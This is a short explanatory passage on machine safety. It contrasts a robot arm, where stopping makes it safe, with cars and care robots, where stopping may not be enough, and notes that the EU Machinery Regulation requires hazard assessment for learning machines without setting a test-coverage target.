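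This approach suits a robot arm because stopping usually makes it safe, whatever the person does next. But a car that stops may be hit from behind, and stopping may not be enough for a mobile care robot either, for example if it is holding someone up. Engineers who build such robots therefore have a reason to list and test situations, even though the standards do not set a coverage target.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, and an independent body must assess certain learning systems that perform safety functions. The regulation does not specify how many situations to test.
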